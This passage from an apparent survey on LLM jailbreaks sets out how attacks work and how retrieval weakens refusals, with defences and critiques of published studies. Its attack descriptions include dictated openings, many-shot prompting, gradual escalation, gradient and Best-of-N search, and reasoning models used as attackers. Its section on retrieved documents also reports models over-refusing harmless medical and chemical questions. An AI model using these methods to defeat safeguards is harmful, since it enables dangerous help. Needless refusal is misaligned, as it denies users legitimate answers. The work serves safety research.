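The user can also leave the request unchanged and restrict the reply, by dictating its opening, banning the usual refusal phrases or demanding a particular format. The first two methods exploit both competing objectives and shallow refusal. Giarrusso and colleagues trace the family to what Perez and Ribeiro called goal hijacking in 2022. Wei and colleagues tested dictated openings and banned phrases separately in 2023. In the challenge, the whole family of conflicting goals succeeded in 11.9% of conversations, while dictated openings succeeded in 31.1% (19 conversations).

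A popular format is a request to complete a piece of code, which makes the harmful content look like a technical exercise. It therefore also involves false framing and some disguise. One attack of this kind succeeded 55% of the time on average across the ten models that Xu and colleagues tested. Compute is no great obstacle to using it, since it took fewer than 900 tokens per request on Llama-3-8B, while the attack that used the most tokens in the comparison took about 444,000.

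A user can impose any of these constraints through a chat window, but someone running an open-weight model can also write the opening of the response directly, as Qi and colleagues did in their experiments. Xu and colleagues exclude this from their threat model because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour, so their success rates may understate what a person with a local copy can achieve.

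The most direct defence is to train the model to recover after a harmful opening. Another defence changes how the system picks tokens, for example by using a second, safety-tuned model at each step. Mia and colleagues tested nine attacks of various classes on Llama-3.1-8B, using 50 harmful requests. A decoding method of this kind cut the average success rate from 34.0% to 17.6%.

### Many examples and gradual escalation

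In many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, the user fills a long input with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and puts the real request at the end. The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. This too is a case of competing objectives, because the model cannot both continue the pattern and refuse the request. The attacker needs a chat window that accepts long inputs.

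The matching defence uses the same mechanism, putting examples of refusals into the input. In tests by Mia and colleagues, this lowered the average success rate of the nine attacks from 34.0% to 20.2%, but the strongest attack's rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

Gradual escalation spreads the attack over a conversation. The user begins with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one, so no single message has to look alarming. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described a well-known version in 2024. Xu and colleagues suggest that escalation works because safety data consists mostly of short, single-turn exchanges and because long conversations drift away from that data. Both are forms of mismatched generalisation. A model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers may add to the effect.

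A multi-turn attack in their tests succeeded on average 61% of the time over the ten models. To see whether an attack works broadly or only on a few models, they compute a concentration index,

C = Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)²

where αᵢ is the attack's success rate on model i. With ten models, C is 0.10 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. The multi-turn attack scored 0.11, which is almost perfectly even. That sounds more impressive than it is, since all 13 attacks scored between 0.11 and 0.16, and 0.16 is roughly what an attack would score if it worked equally well on six models and never on the other four. The high average says more here than the index does.

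None of the five defences handled this attack well on both models. The guard that reads activations stopped only 46% of this attack's successes on Llama and 32% on Mistral, though it stopped at least 96% for every other attack except the translated ones. A defence that rewrites replies stopped 65% on Mistral but under 2% on Llama. Defenders probably need to judge the whole conversation, which is why some training methods now correct the model at each step.

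Giarrusso and colleagues group many-shot jailbreaking and escalation in a family they call "data poisoning", which had the highest success rate of their seven families (17.2%). The name is unfortunate because security researchers normally use it for tampering with training data, whereas these attackers only add text to the conversation.

### Inputs found by automated search

A program can try variants of an input and keep those that bring the model closer to complying. The best-known method, from Zou and colleagues (2023), uses gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the model's probability of giving an affirmative answer. It produces an optimised suffix that usually looks like nonsense. Calculating gradients requires the weights, which every user of an open-weight model has. Some of these suffixes also work on other models, so an attacker can run the search on an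 open-weight model and try the result on a closed one.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes another kind of search, which needs no access to the model's weights. It varies the form of a request until a version succeeds. An analysis of the text attacks found no significant link between the successful variations and the content of the requests. Models given lists of successful and failed versions also could not identify what distinguished them. Like repeated sampling, the attack seems to succeed largely by chance, which would leave developers no particular pattern to train against.

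Xu and colleagues list 34 attacks of all kinds, of which only six need the weights. Three use a stand-in model and queries to the target, and the other 25 need only the target's inputs and outputs. Open weights therefore add some powerful methods to the many that don't require them.

Jain and colleagues (2023) proposed three simple defences: flagging text that a language model finds very improbable, rewording or re-splitting the input, and training on examples of attacks. As *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) reports their findings, these work because searching for text is so expensive that attackers struggle to adapt. That was reasonable for strings of nonsense, but it has aged badly in one respect. In the tests by Mia and colleagues, gradient search failed on all 50 requests even without a defence, while a search that evolves readable prompts succeeded on 76%, more than any other attack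 they tried. A filter for improbable text has much less to detect in a readable prompt. (The 50 requests come from a public set that Zou and colleagues released with their attack, and developers may have trained against it.)

Rewording the input still stopped the readable attack completely and cut the average success rate over all nine attacks to 0.7%. But it also made Llama refuse more harmless prompts. On a separate set of these, many of which sound dangerous, the share that Llama wholly or partly refused rose from 8.0% to 33.2%. One filter in the same tests stopped every attack but also refused every harmless prompt, so its perfect score doesn't show that it can tell the two apart.

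### Another model as the attacker

A user can give a second model the goal and have it write the jailbreak prompts. Perez and colleagues used one language model to test another in 2022. Chao and colleagues (2023) added a loop in which the attacking model revises each failed prompt, and needed fewer than twenty queries per success, according to Mao and colleagues. The attacker needs access to the target's chat window or API and a second model that will write the prompts.

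*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, February 2026) reports that four reasoning models achieved a jailbreak success rate of 97.14% across all pairings with nine target models. The reasoning models planned their attacks in text that the targets could not see. The result implies that a user with suitable instructions for such a model needs little skill in jailbreaking.

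The 97.14% is the share of harmful requests (68 of 70) that received the highest harm score in at least one of the 36 pairings, not the success rate of a typical pairing. The most successful attacking model, DeepSeek-R1, got that score on 90% of the requests with at least one target, and the least successful, Qwen3 235B, on 12.9%. Among the targets, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring response to 2.9% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. The judges reserved this score for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, but the researchers could not check whether all of it was accurate.

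Two control experiments support the claim that reasoning ability matters. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, the responses were rarely harmful. When they used DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker, only four of 900 responses got the highest score. The gap is large, but a test of one non-reasoning model on a subset of requests is weak evidence for a general rule.

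Jailbreaking one model with another still takes some skill. The researchers refined the attacking models' instructions through extensive testing and suggested persuasive strategies in them. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to work. But once one person has written effective instructions, others can reuse them, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B are open-weight, so no host can cut off their use.

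Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a defence that adds a fixed safety instruction to every message the target receives. When DeepSeek-R1 was the attacker, only five of 900 prompts then led to the highest harm score, and the average peak score fell from 4.0 to 2.6 on a 0-to-5 scale. They did not measure how much the instruction makes the target less helpful with ordinary requests.

### Why the classes overlap

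Published surveys classify attacks by different criteria. Giarrusso and colleagues classify prompts, most of them hand-written, by linguistic mechanism. Xu and colleagues also classify by mechanism, but some of their seven types are defined by a weakness or a strategy, and another by the tool that wrote the prompt. Mia and colleagues classify attacks that don't need the model's weights by where they enter the system, such as the user's message or the model's planning, tools or memory. They classify attacks that do need the weights by optimisation method. This second group includes removing the refusal direction from a model, which in this report's terms is refusal removal, not a jailbreak.

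*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) argues that most earlier schemes record the form of a prompt but not the threat. It sorts harmful prompts by the kind of cyberattack they would serve, such as phishing. This is useful for understanding what an attacker wants, but much less useful for repairing a model's refusals, because the same phishing request can arrive in any of the eight forms.

Mao and colleagues classify attacks by the stage and level at which they act and by the attacker's access. They note that methods combining several strategies still lack a clear taxonomy. Their own scheme, for example, lists the method of Chao and colleagues under both chains of prompts and prompt rewriting. They also count retrieval-augmented generation among the jailbreak methods that act on a model's reasoning. The jailbreak label fits when an attacker plants false documents, but not when a user's plain question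 happens to retrieve Wikipedia paragraphs.

Most attacks in use belong to more than one class. Conversations in the Rome challenge were labelled with an average of about 1.7 families of technique. Attackers have good reason to combine classes because they remove different obstacles. A disguise may get the request past a filter, a story makes the model more likely to engage with it, and a dictated opening makes the first words of a refusal less likely. The most effective pair in the challenge, a constraint on the opening and a legitimate task set beside the harmful one, succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations. A well-known group of online prompts that mixes fiction with conflicting goals succeeded in 7 of 22.

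However, adding more techniques does not seem to help in itself. The successful conversations averaged about 1.7 families, the same as the whole set. Which techniques are combined may matter more than how many, or the students may have added more when a task was going badly.

The table gives the main weakness behind each class. "Chat window" includes an API that accepts prompts and returns responses.

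| Class | Weakness exploited | Access needed | Defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play and false framing | Competing objectives | Chat window | Safety training on such prompts; judging the reconstructed request |
| Persuasion and claimed authority | Competing objectives | Chat window | Safety reminder in the system prompt |
| Disguise by encoding, language or euphemism | Mismatched generalisation | Chat window | Guards that read text or activations |
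| Constraints on the answer | Competing objectives, shallow refusal | Chat window; more effective with control of the response | Training to recover after a harmful opening; safer choice of tokens |
| Many examples | In-context learning competing with refusal | Chat window that accepts long inputs | Examples of refusals in the input |
| Gradual escalation | Mismatched generalisation, pressure to stay consistent | Chat window that keeps the conversation | Checks and training that cover whole conversations |
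| Automated search | Shallow refusal, chance variation in refusals | Weights for gradient search; otherwise repeated queries | Filters for improbable text, rewording, training on attacks |
| Another model as attacker | Any of the above | Chat window and a willing attacking model | Safety instruction added to every message; checks on responses |

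## How retrieved documents weaken refusals

Each of the eight classes of jailbreak requires someone to write or search for an unusual input. Retrieved documents can weaken refusals even when the user asks a harmful question in plain words and nobody has tampered with the documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser credit An and colleagues with pointing this out first.

### The same questions with and without Wikipedia

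An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, nine of them open-weight. The questions came from nine public datasets and covered 16 categories of risk. Each model answered each question twice, once from its own knowledge and once when given five Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers kept the instructions as similar as they could, so that any difference would come mainly from the documents. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labelled every response as safe or unsafe.

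Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe responses with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 questions to a little over 500. It gave unsafe responses in 7 of the 16 categories without retrieved documents and in all 16 with them.

The 9.2% rate is far below what the strongest jailbreaks achieve, but these users asked directly, without a jailbreak. The rate covers 16 categories, which include tailored financial advice and political campaigning as well as malware and physical harm, so it does not measure help with weapons specifically. An and colleagues acknowledge that some answers would be acceptable in other settings, such as legal answers drawn from a collection of statutes.

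A model told to use only the retrieved documents was about as unsafe as one told it could also use what it already knew, so an operator can't rely on the stricter RAG instruction as a safety measure.

### Most of the unsafe answers came with harmless documents

An and colleagues checked whether the models were simply passing on harmful answers from Wikipedia. They used Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B to look for such answers in the retrieved paragraphs, counted a paragraph as harmful only if both flagged it, and then corrected false alarms by hand. Only 5.3% of the five-paragraph sets contained at least one harmful paragraph, and most of those sets were about well-known malware.

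For Llama-3-8B, the chance of an unsafe response was 7.9% with a harmless set and 31.5% with a harmful one. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of set was:

P(unsafe) = 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

Harmless sets therefore account for 7.5 of the 9.2 percentage points, or about 82% of the unsafe responses. A harmful set made an unsafe response four times as likely, but harmful sets were rare. Replacing every harmful set with an ordinary harmless one would have lowered the rate of unsafe responses only from 9.2% to about 7.9%.

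Requiring both models to agree before labeling a paragraph harmful avoids false alarms but misses some harmful paragraphs, and the hand correction did not look for those. But these errors would have to be very common to explain the result. If truly harmless documents had no effect and the missed harmful sets acted like the ones the judges caught, about a quarter of the "harmless" sets would have to be harmful to raise the rate from 0.3% to 7.9%.

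The labels Llama Guard 2 gave the responses are a bigger worry, because it agreed with a second judge only 85% of the time. An and colleagues used it in every setting, which cancels some of the error. But a judge is more likely to flag a harmless summary of a grim topic than a refusal, and retrieval produces more summaries, so some of the measured rise may be false alarms.

The table gives the figures for all eleven models. The last column repeats the calculation above for each model, so its values may differ slightly from the measured rates.

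| Model | Unsafe, no retrieval | Unsafe, harmless documents | Unsafe, harmful documents | Unsafe overall with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
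| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Zephyr, a version of Mistral with its safety behaviour taken out, had little left to lose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed very safe throughout.

An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. This holds as a rough ranking, since the two Mistral models and Zephyr are the least safe with or without retrieval. It is less helpful for choosing among safe models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B all had unsafe response rates of 0.3% without retrieval, but with it the two Llamas were almost nine times as unsafe as Claude. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a similar exception in Qwen-2.5-7B, which was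 the third safest of their five models without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer.

### What the models did with harmless text

An and colleagues read a sample of cases to see how a harmless document can lead to an unsafe answer, and noticed two kinds of behaviour. In the first, the model put harmless facts to a harmful use. In one case, it turned a retrieved paragraph about how police use GPS trackers to follow a fleeing car into advice for the driver. In another, it used a text on how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial.

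In the second behaviour, the model added harmful content from its own knowledge, even though it was instructed to use only the documents. It had not produced this content without retrieval. The researchers give no counts, so it is unclear which behaviour is more common. The difference matters to an operator, who can edit the documents but not what the model learned in pretraining.

A test with 445 harmless questions measured how readily models ignore supplied documents in general. Each question came with five random paragraphs, so a model relying on the documents alone should get every answer wrong. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly and Llama-2-70B 21.1%, clearly from memory. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly.

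Llama-3-8B is puzzling because it hardly ever used its own knowledge when given irrelevant paragraphs, yet An and colleagues believe it did so when the question was harmful and the paragraphs were relevant. They suspect that relevant documents make the model treat the topic as acceptable, and that once it starts to answer, it draws on all its knowledge to be helpful. On this view, safety training taught the model to refuse questions but not to refuse while summarising sources.

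This suspicion is consistent with mismatched generalisation. It is also consistent with competing objectives, because the instruction to answer from the documents conflicts with refusing. The experiment does not test the idea directly, and An and colleagues leave that to later work on the models' internals.

### Why Gemma-7B only looked safe

With retrieval, Gemma-7B's rate of unsafe responses fell slightly, from 3.4% to about 2.9%, which was the second-lowest of any model. It seemed to be the only model that retrieved documents did not make less safe.

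Much of Gemma's apparent safety on the harmful questions was probably a failure to find things in a text. When it was given 445 harmless questions, each with paragraphs that contained the right answer, it answered only 42.5% correctly, while the other ten models scored between 63.6% and 77.8%. It also refused 22.2% of these questions, often claiming that the documents held nothing relevant. No other model refused more than 4.7%. On the harmful questions, Gemma's rate of unsafe responses rose to 15.9% when the documents contained a harmful answer, which was higher than Llama-2-70B's rate.

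A model can read well and still get a low score, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy on the harmless questions (77.8%) and was also the safest model with retrieval. A safety figure for a RAG system means little without the system's accuracy on harmless questions.

### Models that do their own searching

An and colleagues always ran the retriever, with the user's question as the query. Many newer systems are agents, in which the model can answer without searching or write its own search queries. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested agents built on four open-weight models and on GPT-4o-mini. One agent searched Wikipedia and two searched the open web.

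They also tested copies of the four open models with refusals removed by suppressing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described. No such copy of GPT-4o-mini exists, because its weights are private. A judge model rated each response for refusal, bias and harm, and its ratings agreed well with people's on samples of 50.

Two of their four benchmarks concern harmful requests. XSTest supplied 200 unsafe prompts, and SafeArena 250 harmful tasks for web agents. The table shows the share that each model refused. "Web" is the agent that uses the same software as the Wikipedia agent, and "+ prompts" means the researchers added safety instructions.

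| Benchmark and model | No retrieval | Refusals removed, no retrieval | Wikipedia | Wikipedia + prompts | Web | Web + prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest: Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 6% | 68% | 84% | 55% | 77% |
| XSTest: Llama 3.2-3B | 98% | 79% | 86% | 97% | 88% | 87% |
| XSTest: Gemma 3-4B | 98% | 75% | 79% | 83% | 78% | 93% |
| XSTest: Mistral-7B v0.3 | 95% | 47% | 81% | 87% | 79% | 78% |
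| XSTest: GPT-4o-mini | 96% | – | 85% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| SafeArena: Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 10% | 62% | 68% | 67% | 65% |
| SafeArena: Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 58% | 65% | 75% | 62% | 79% |
| SafeArena: Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 24% | 63% | 79% | 61% | 79% |
| SafeArena: Mistral-7B v0.3 | 86% | 46% | 57% | 70% | 57% | 55% |
| SafeArena: GPT-4o-mini | 75% | – | 68% | 70% | 57% | 73% |

Every model refused harmful requests less often with retrieval. With Wikipedia, the average refusal rate fell from 97% to 80% on XSTest and from 84% to 63% on SafeArena. Open web search lowered it by only two more points on each. Most of the drop therefore came from adding any retrieval at all, although Yu and colleagues describe safety as declining with broader access. A single retrieved document was enough to produce a notable drop.

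When a model stops refusing a prompt, its answer may still be harmless. With web search, Llama's refusal rate on the XSTest prompts fell by ten percentage points, but its average safety score fell only slightly, from 4.96 to 4.88 out of 5. It seems that the model often replaced a refusal with a harmless answer on these prompts. On the SafeArena tasks, the score fell further, from 4.71 to 4.18.

In the paper's main results on harmful requests, the two web agents built on safety-trained models refused more often than the copies with refusals removed in all 24 comparisons without safety prompts. These results do not support the paper's most striking claim, that such agents often behave less safely than the altered copies. The claim does hold for many of the questions about bias, such as which of two groups is more likely to hold a certain job. However, a retrieved statistic can answer such a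 question, and answering it is not obviously a failure.

A separate test on harmful requests does fit the claim. Llama 3.2-3B refused 68% of the XSTest prompts and 36% of the SafeArena tasks when Yu and colleagues gave it a retriever that matches by meaning instead of keywords. The altered copy refused 78% and 54%. But the altered copies are not equally useful for comparison. Llama's still refused nearly four in five XSTest prompts in both tests, so the alteration had hardly removed its refusals.

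In the Gemma 3 family, retrieval weakened refusals less in larger models. Retrieval from Wikipedia lowered refusals on SafeArena by 58 points in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 21 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. On XSTest, the drops were 31 and 6 points. Retrieval still lowered refusals at every size, as Yu and colleagues stress.

These experiments can't fully separate the effect of the documents from that of the rest of the agent. The agent's instructions to search, fetch and summarise may weaken refusals whatever the search returns. Yu and colleagues offer this as one of two possible explanations. The other is that retrieved text changes the model's task from judging a request to summarising information, which is close to what An and colleagues suspect.

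### Do safety prompts fail?

Yu and colleagues list as a finding that "prompt-level mitigation strategies fail", but later write more mildly that safety prompts raise refusal rates by a limited amount. These prompts ask the model to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before it searches, and to check its answer for accuracy and ethical problems before it replies.

Their own table allows a more exact answer. Let r₀ be the refusal rate without retrieval, r_a the rate for the agent and r_s the rate for the agent with safety prompts. The share of the lost refusals that the prompts restore is

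ρ = (r_s − r_a) / (r₀ − r_a)

On SafeArena, retrieval from Wikipedia lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 88% to 63%, and the prompts raised it back to 79%. The prompts therefore recovered 64% of the loss (ρ = (79 − 63) / (88 − 63)). Across all 30 combinations of five models, three agents and two benchmarks of harmful requests, retrieval lowered the refusal rate by about 20 percentage points on average, and the prompts restored about 9 points, or 44% of the loss.

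The prompts' effect varied widely between models. They restored 67% of the lost refusals for Llama, 63% for Gemma, 36% for both Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, and 24% for Mistral. In one case, Llama on SafeArena with the second web agent, they restored all the lost refusals. In 6 of the 30 cases, refusal rates fell when the researchers added the prompts, usually by a point or two, although the rate for GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia fell nine points on XSTest. Many of the individual rates have margins of error of 5 to 12 points, so only the broad pattern is reasonably reliable.

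Safety prompts recover a good part of the loss in some models and little in others, but rarely all of it, so "fail" is too strong a word. Mistral also gained almost nothing from a safety reminder against persuasion attacks, and its lighter safety training may explain both results.

The prompts tested were also fairly mild. The first invites the model to reword the search neutrally if it sees a problem, and neither prompt simply tells it to decline harmful requests. Firmer wording might work better, but perhaps the model would also refuse more harmless questions.

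### Later studies, and the age of the models

The effect has held up in later work, though its size varies a lot. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open-weight models a harmful request and a web page to fetch and use. The share of responses that gave at least partial harmful help rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one, and the average harm score rose from 1.80 to 2.66 on a 1-to-5 scale. All the models had a standard safety prompt throughout, which is further evidence that such a prompt is not enough to prevent harmful responses.

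These rates are much higher than most of those An and colleagues found, at least partly because of the set-up. Nawal and colleagues chose pages for their relevance to the harmful request, told the model to base its answer on them, and counted partial compliance as a success. When the page was off topic, the average score returned to about its starting level.

Some closed models were less vulnerable than the open-weight models. When the retrieved pages argued against the harmful act, the average score rose by 0.45 points for the open-weight models, but by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. Two Gemini models, which are also closed, were about as vulnerable as the open-weight ones.

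*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that search agents gave harmful output up to twice as often as the models they were built on. After further training that rewarded only correct answers to ordinary questions, which is how many developers train search agents, they did so up to three times as often. Harmful output was also more common when the agent chose to search than when it answered directly, but searching may not be the cause, since a model already inclined to help would presumably search more.

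Indira Saravanan and Fraser come closest to repeating the Wikipedia experiment. Their results only partly support its findings, because documents that did not contain the answer made some models less safe but left others about as safe as before.

These studies, including those published in 2026, tested only models from 2023 to 2025, and most of the open-weight ones were small. The Gemma results suggest the effect may be smaller in larger models, but Llama-3-70B was barely safer with retrieval than Llama-3-8B, so size alone is not a reliable guide.

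Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, mixed harmful passages into the documents for harmless medical, chemical and general questions. Some models then refused to answer, depending on how much harmful text there was, where it appeared among the documents and how the developer had trained the model. A RAG system in a hospital or chemistry department could therefore refuse legitimate questions because of the documents it retrieved, while answering some harmful questions that the model alone would have refused.

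## Whether the answer, the topic or the length of the text is to blame

To know what to fix, an operator needs to know why retrieved text weakens refusals. Most of the unsafe answers that An and colleagues recorded came with harmless documents, so removing documents that contain harmful answers would probably not be enough. Text on a harmful topic may lead the model to produce harmful information it learned in training. If so, even a page of safety warnings could weaken refusals, and an operator could hardly remove every relevant page without making retrieval useless.

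Two other explanations do not depend on the subject of the text. Safety training mostly uses short exchanges, so any long input might differ too much from the conditions in which a model learned to refuse. The act of fetching may also matter, because a model that looks up a page in response to a harmful request has already taken a step towards fulfilling it, which might make it more likely to answer.

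The earlier experiments cannot separate these explanations. When An and colleagues supplied more documents, unsafe answers became more likely, as the length explanation predicts, but the added documents were also relevant to the question. Yu and colleagues found almost the opposite with Llama 3.2-3B. Refusals fell only slightly further when they replaced a single document with repeated searches that returned ten documents each. Better search queries, which found about three times as many of the relevant documents in a separate test, did not make the model less safe. They concluded that the mere presence of retrieved text makes the model less safe, regardless of the text's amount or accuracy. However, they did not test this claim with text on an unrelated subject.

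### One question, four kinds of context

Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed their benchmark to change the documents while keeping the question the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles and wrote harmful questions that the articles could answer. The tests use 346 of these questions, on subjects from fraud to chemical weapons. Each model answered every question under four conditions:

- with no documents;
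- with one article that contains the answer;
- with up to three articles on the topic that do not contain the answer;
- with up to three random articles on harmless subjects, such as birds.

The researchers supplied the articles directly instead of using a retriever. A second model classified 58% of the "answer" articles as containing enough for a substantial answer and the other 42% as containing part of one. It classified none of the on-topic sets as answering the question.

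A judge model then compared each response with a reference answer and marked it accurate if it conveyed at least one of the specific facts or methods in the reference. Two people checked 100 of these labels, and one agreed with the judge on 95 and the other on 96. The table gives the share of responses that were accurate, and therefore useful to someone seeking the harmful information.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | On topic, no answer | Random |
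|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Llama accurately answered about 22 of the 346 questions from its own knowledge, 143 when it had an article with the answer, 15 with on-topic articles and one with random articles. Qwen answered 55, 287, 60 and 8, in the same order.

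Having the answer in the text matters a great deal. Some of the increase reflects knowledge rather than willingness, since a model cannot answer accurately without the facts. But guard classifiers also judged responses harmful most often in this condition, for all five models. The rise tended to be largest for technical subjects such as explosives and radiological weapons, where a source probably helps a model most.

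All five models scored between 82% and 92% on harmless questions with the answer supplied, so those that gave fewer harmful answers were not simply worse readers, as Gemma-7B had been in the Wikipedia experiment. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected the better readers to give more accurate harmful answers too, but found a correlation of −0.70 between the two scores. They suggest that the more capable models may also have better safeguards. With only five models, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in five, so the result casts doubt on the expected link but does not establish that better readers give less accurate harmful answers.

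### Accurate answers and harmful answers

Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured harm separately from accuracy. They had three guard classifiers label each response and counted it as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The classifiers often disagreed. Fewer responses were unsafe by this measure than were accurate. Some of the accurate responses counted as safe described historical events or non-violent crimes, and the researchers think the classifiers probably should have flagged them. In others, the model gave the information but said it was for educational purposes only.

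A response can also be harmful without being accurate, because it may offer dangerous help that differs from the reference answer. When Qwen received on-topic articles, its accuracy hardly changed, going from 15.9% to 17.3%, but its rate of judged harm rose clearly above the rate without documents. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical agent when it had no documents. With on-topic articles, it said they lacked the details but gave general guidance on the task anyway. With random articles, it said they lacked the information and stopped.

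Qwen therefore behaved as the topic explanation predicts, but the other four models mostly did not. Judged harm in Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to about its level without documents or fell below it, and in Phi it rose only slightly from a very low level.

These results may understate the effect of the topic because the instructions changed along with the documents. The researchers told the models to answer from their own knowledge when there were no documents, and to use only the documents when there were. Refusals for lack of information, rather than unwillingness, generally became more common with on-topic articles and more common still with random ones. The fall in Gemma's accuracy from 25.7% to 8.7% is probably due largely to the instruction to use only the documents, and is weak evidence of any change in Gemma's willingness to help.

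### Pages that argue against the request

In their web page experiment, Nawal and colleagues took 320 harmful requests from a public benchmark and collected 1,405 relevant pages. GPT-4 rated each page's stance towards the request from 1 (opposes it or warns against it) to 5 (provides exactly what it asks for). GPT-4o then scored the eight open-weight models' responses from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

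| Context | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Off-topic page | 1.72 |
| Relevant page, all stances | 2.66 |
| Stance 1: opposes the request | 2.25 |
| Stance 2: discusses the topic only | 2.73 |
| Stance 3: provides a little of what the request asks for | 2.71 |
| Stance 4: provides most of it | 2.71 |
| Stance 5: provides all of it | 2.91 |

Relevance to the request made the largest difference. The off-topic pages also covered dangerous subjects (malware for cash machines, an illegal drug and a security flaw in Linux), and some gave instructions. Dangerous text evidently weakens refusals only when it concerns the subject of the request.

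Opposing pages raised the mean in seven of the eight models, and the increase was statistically reliable in five. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page, but wrote one after reading an organisation's plan for dealing with bomb threats. Nawal and colleagues call this the "Safe Source Paradox". An operator who restricts retrieval to warnings and safety advice may still make the system less safe than it would be without retrieval.

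### Length on its own does little

The random articles made all five models in the Wikipedia benchmark safer, which counts against the length explanation. However, the models may have declined only because they could not find the answer, and the texts were not equally long. In the one published example that gives lengths, the three random articles totalled about 8,300 characters, compared with 9,200 for the article with the answer and 33,900 for the on-topic articles.

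Nawal and colleagues measured the probability that two Qwen models would open a response with a word typical of refusals. Without a page, it was 83% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 92% for the 14-billion-parameter one. An opposing page on the topic cut these figures to 18% and 30%, while an unrelated article of the same length left them at 77% and 79%. However, the list of typical openings includes "Unfortunately", which could just as well begin a statement that the article does not contain the answer.

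Another of their experiments avoids this ambiguity. Six models first fetched a Wikipedia article about bicycles and then received the harmful request in plain words, with no mention of the article, so they could not decline by saying that the article lacked the information. Their mean harm score was 1.74, compared with 1.80 when the same models had no article. Irrelevant text does not seem to make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request.

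A 400-word summary of a relevant page still produced about two thirds of the rise seen with the full page, so length alone poorly explains the effect at the lengths common in retrieval. The experiments do not cover much longer inputs, such as those used in many-shot jailbreaking.

The same evidence counts against Yu and colleagues' view that the mere presence of retrieved text causes the harm. The two causes they proposed, a change of task and the agent's instructions, may still contribute. But Nawal and colleagues' models received the same instructions and made the same fetch when the page was off topic, and harm did not rise on average. A change of task could therefore raise harm only if the model found something relevant to summarise.

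### What the additive formula can and cannot explain

Nawal and colleagues divide the rise in harm from a relevant page into three parts:

ΔH = α + β·B + γ·(s − 1)/4

ΔH is the rise in mean harm over the level without a page. B is 1 if the model fetches the page in response to the harmful request and 0 if it fetched the page beforehand. The page's stance, s, ranges from 1 to 5, so (s − 1)/4 ranges from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for a page that provides everything. The constants α, β and γ measure the effects of relevance, commitment and stance.

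Two of them follow from the published averages. The mean was 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the request and 2.44 when it had fetched the page earlier, so β = 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22. The mean was 2.91 for pages that provide everything and 2.25 for opposing pages, so γ = 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66.

The proper way to calculate α is to take opposing pages that the model fetched beforehand and subtract the level without a page. Nawal and colleagues do not give that average for the open-weight models, even in their appendix, so it has to come by subtraction. For an opposing page fetched in response to the request, the stance term is zero and the formula becomes

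2.25 − 1.80 = α + β

0.45 = α + 0.22

α ≈ 0.23

This assumes that commitment has the same effect with opposing pages as it has on average.

The formula can then predict averages that were not used to derive it. Across the five stances, (s − 1)/4 averages 0.5, so the predicted rise is 0.23 + 0.22 + 0.33 = 0.78, fairly close to the actual rise of 0.86. For pages that only discuss the topic (stance 2), the formula predicts a harm score of about 2.42, but the actual score was 2.73.

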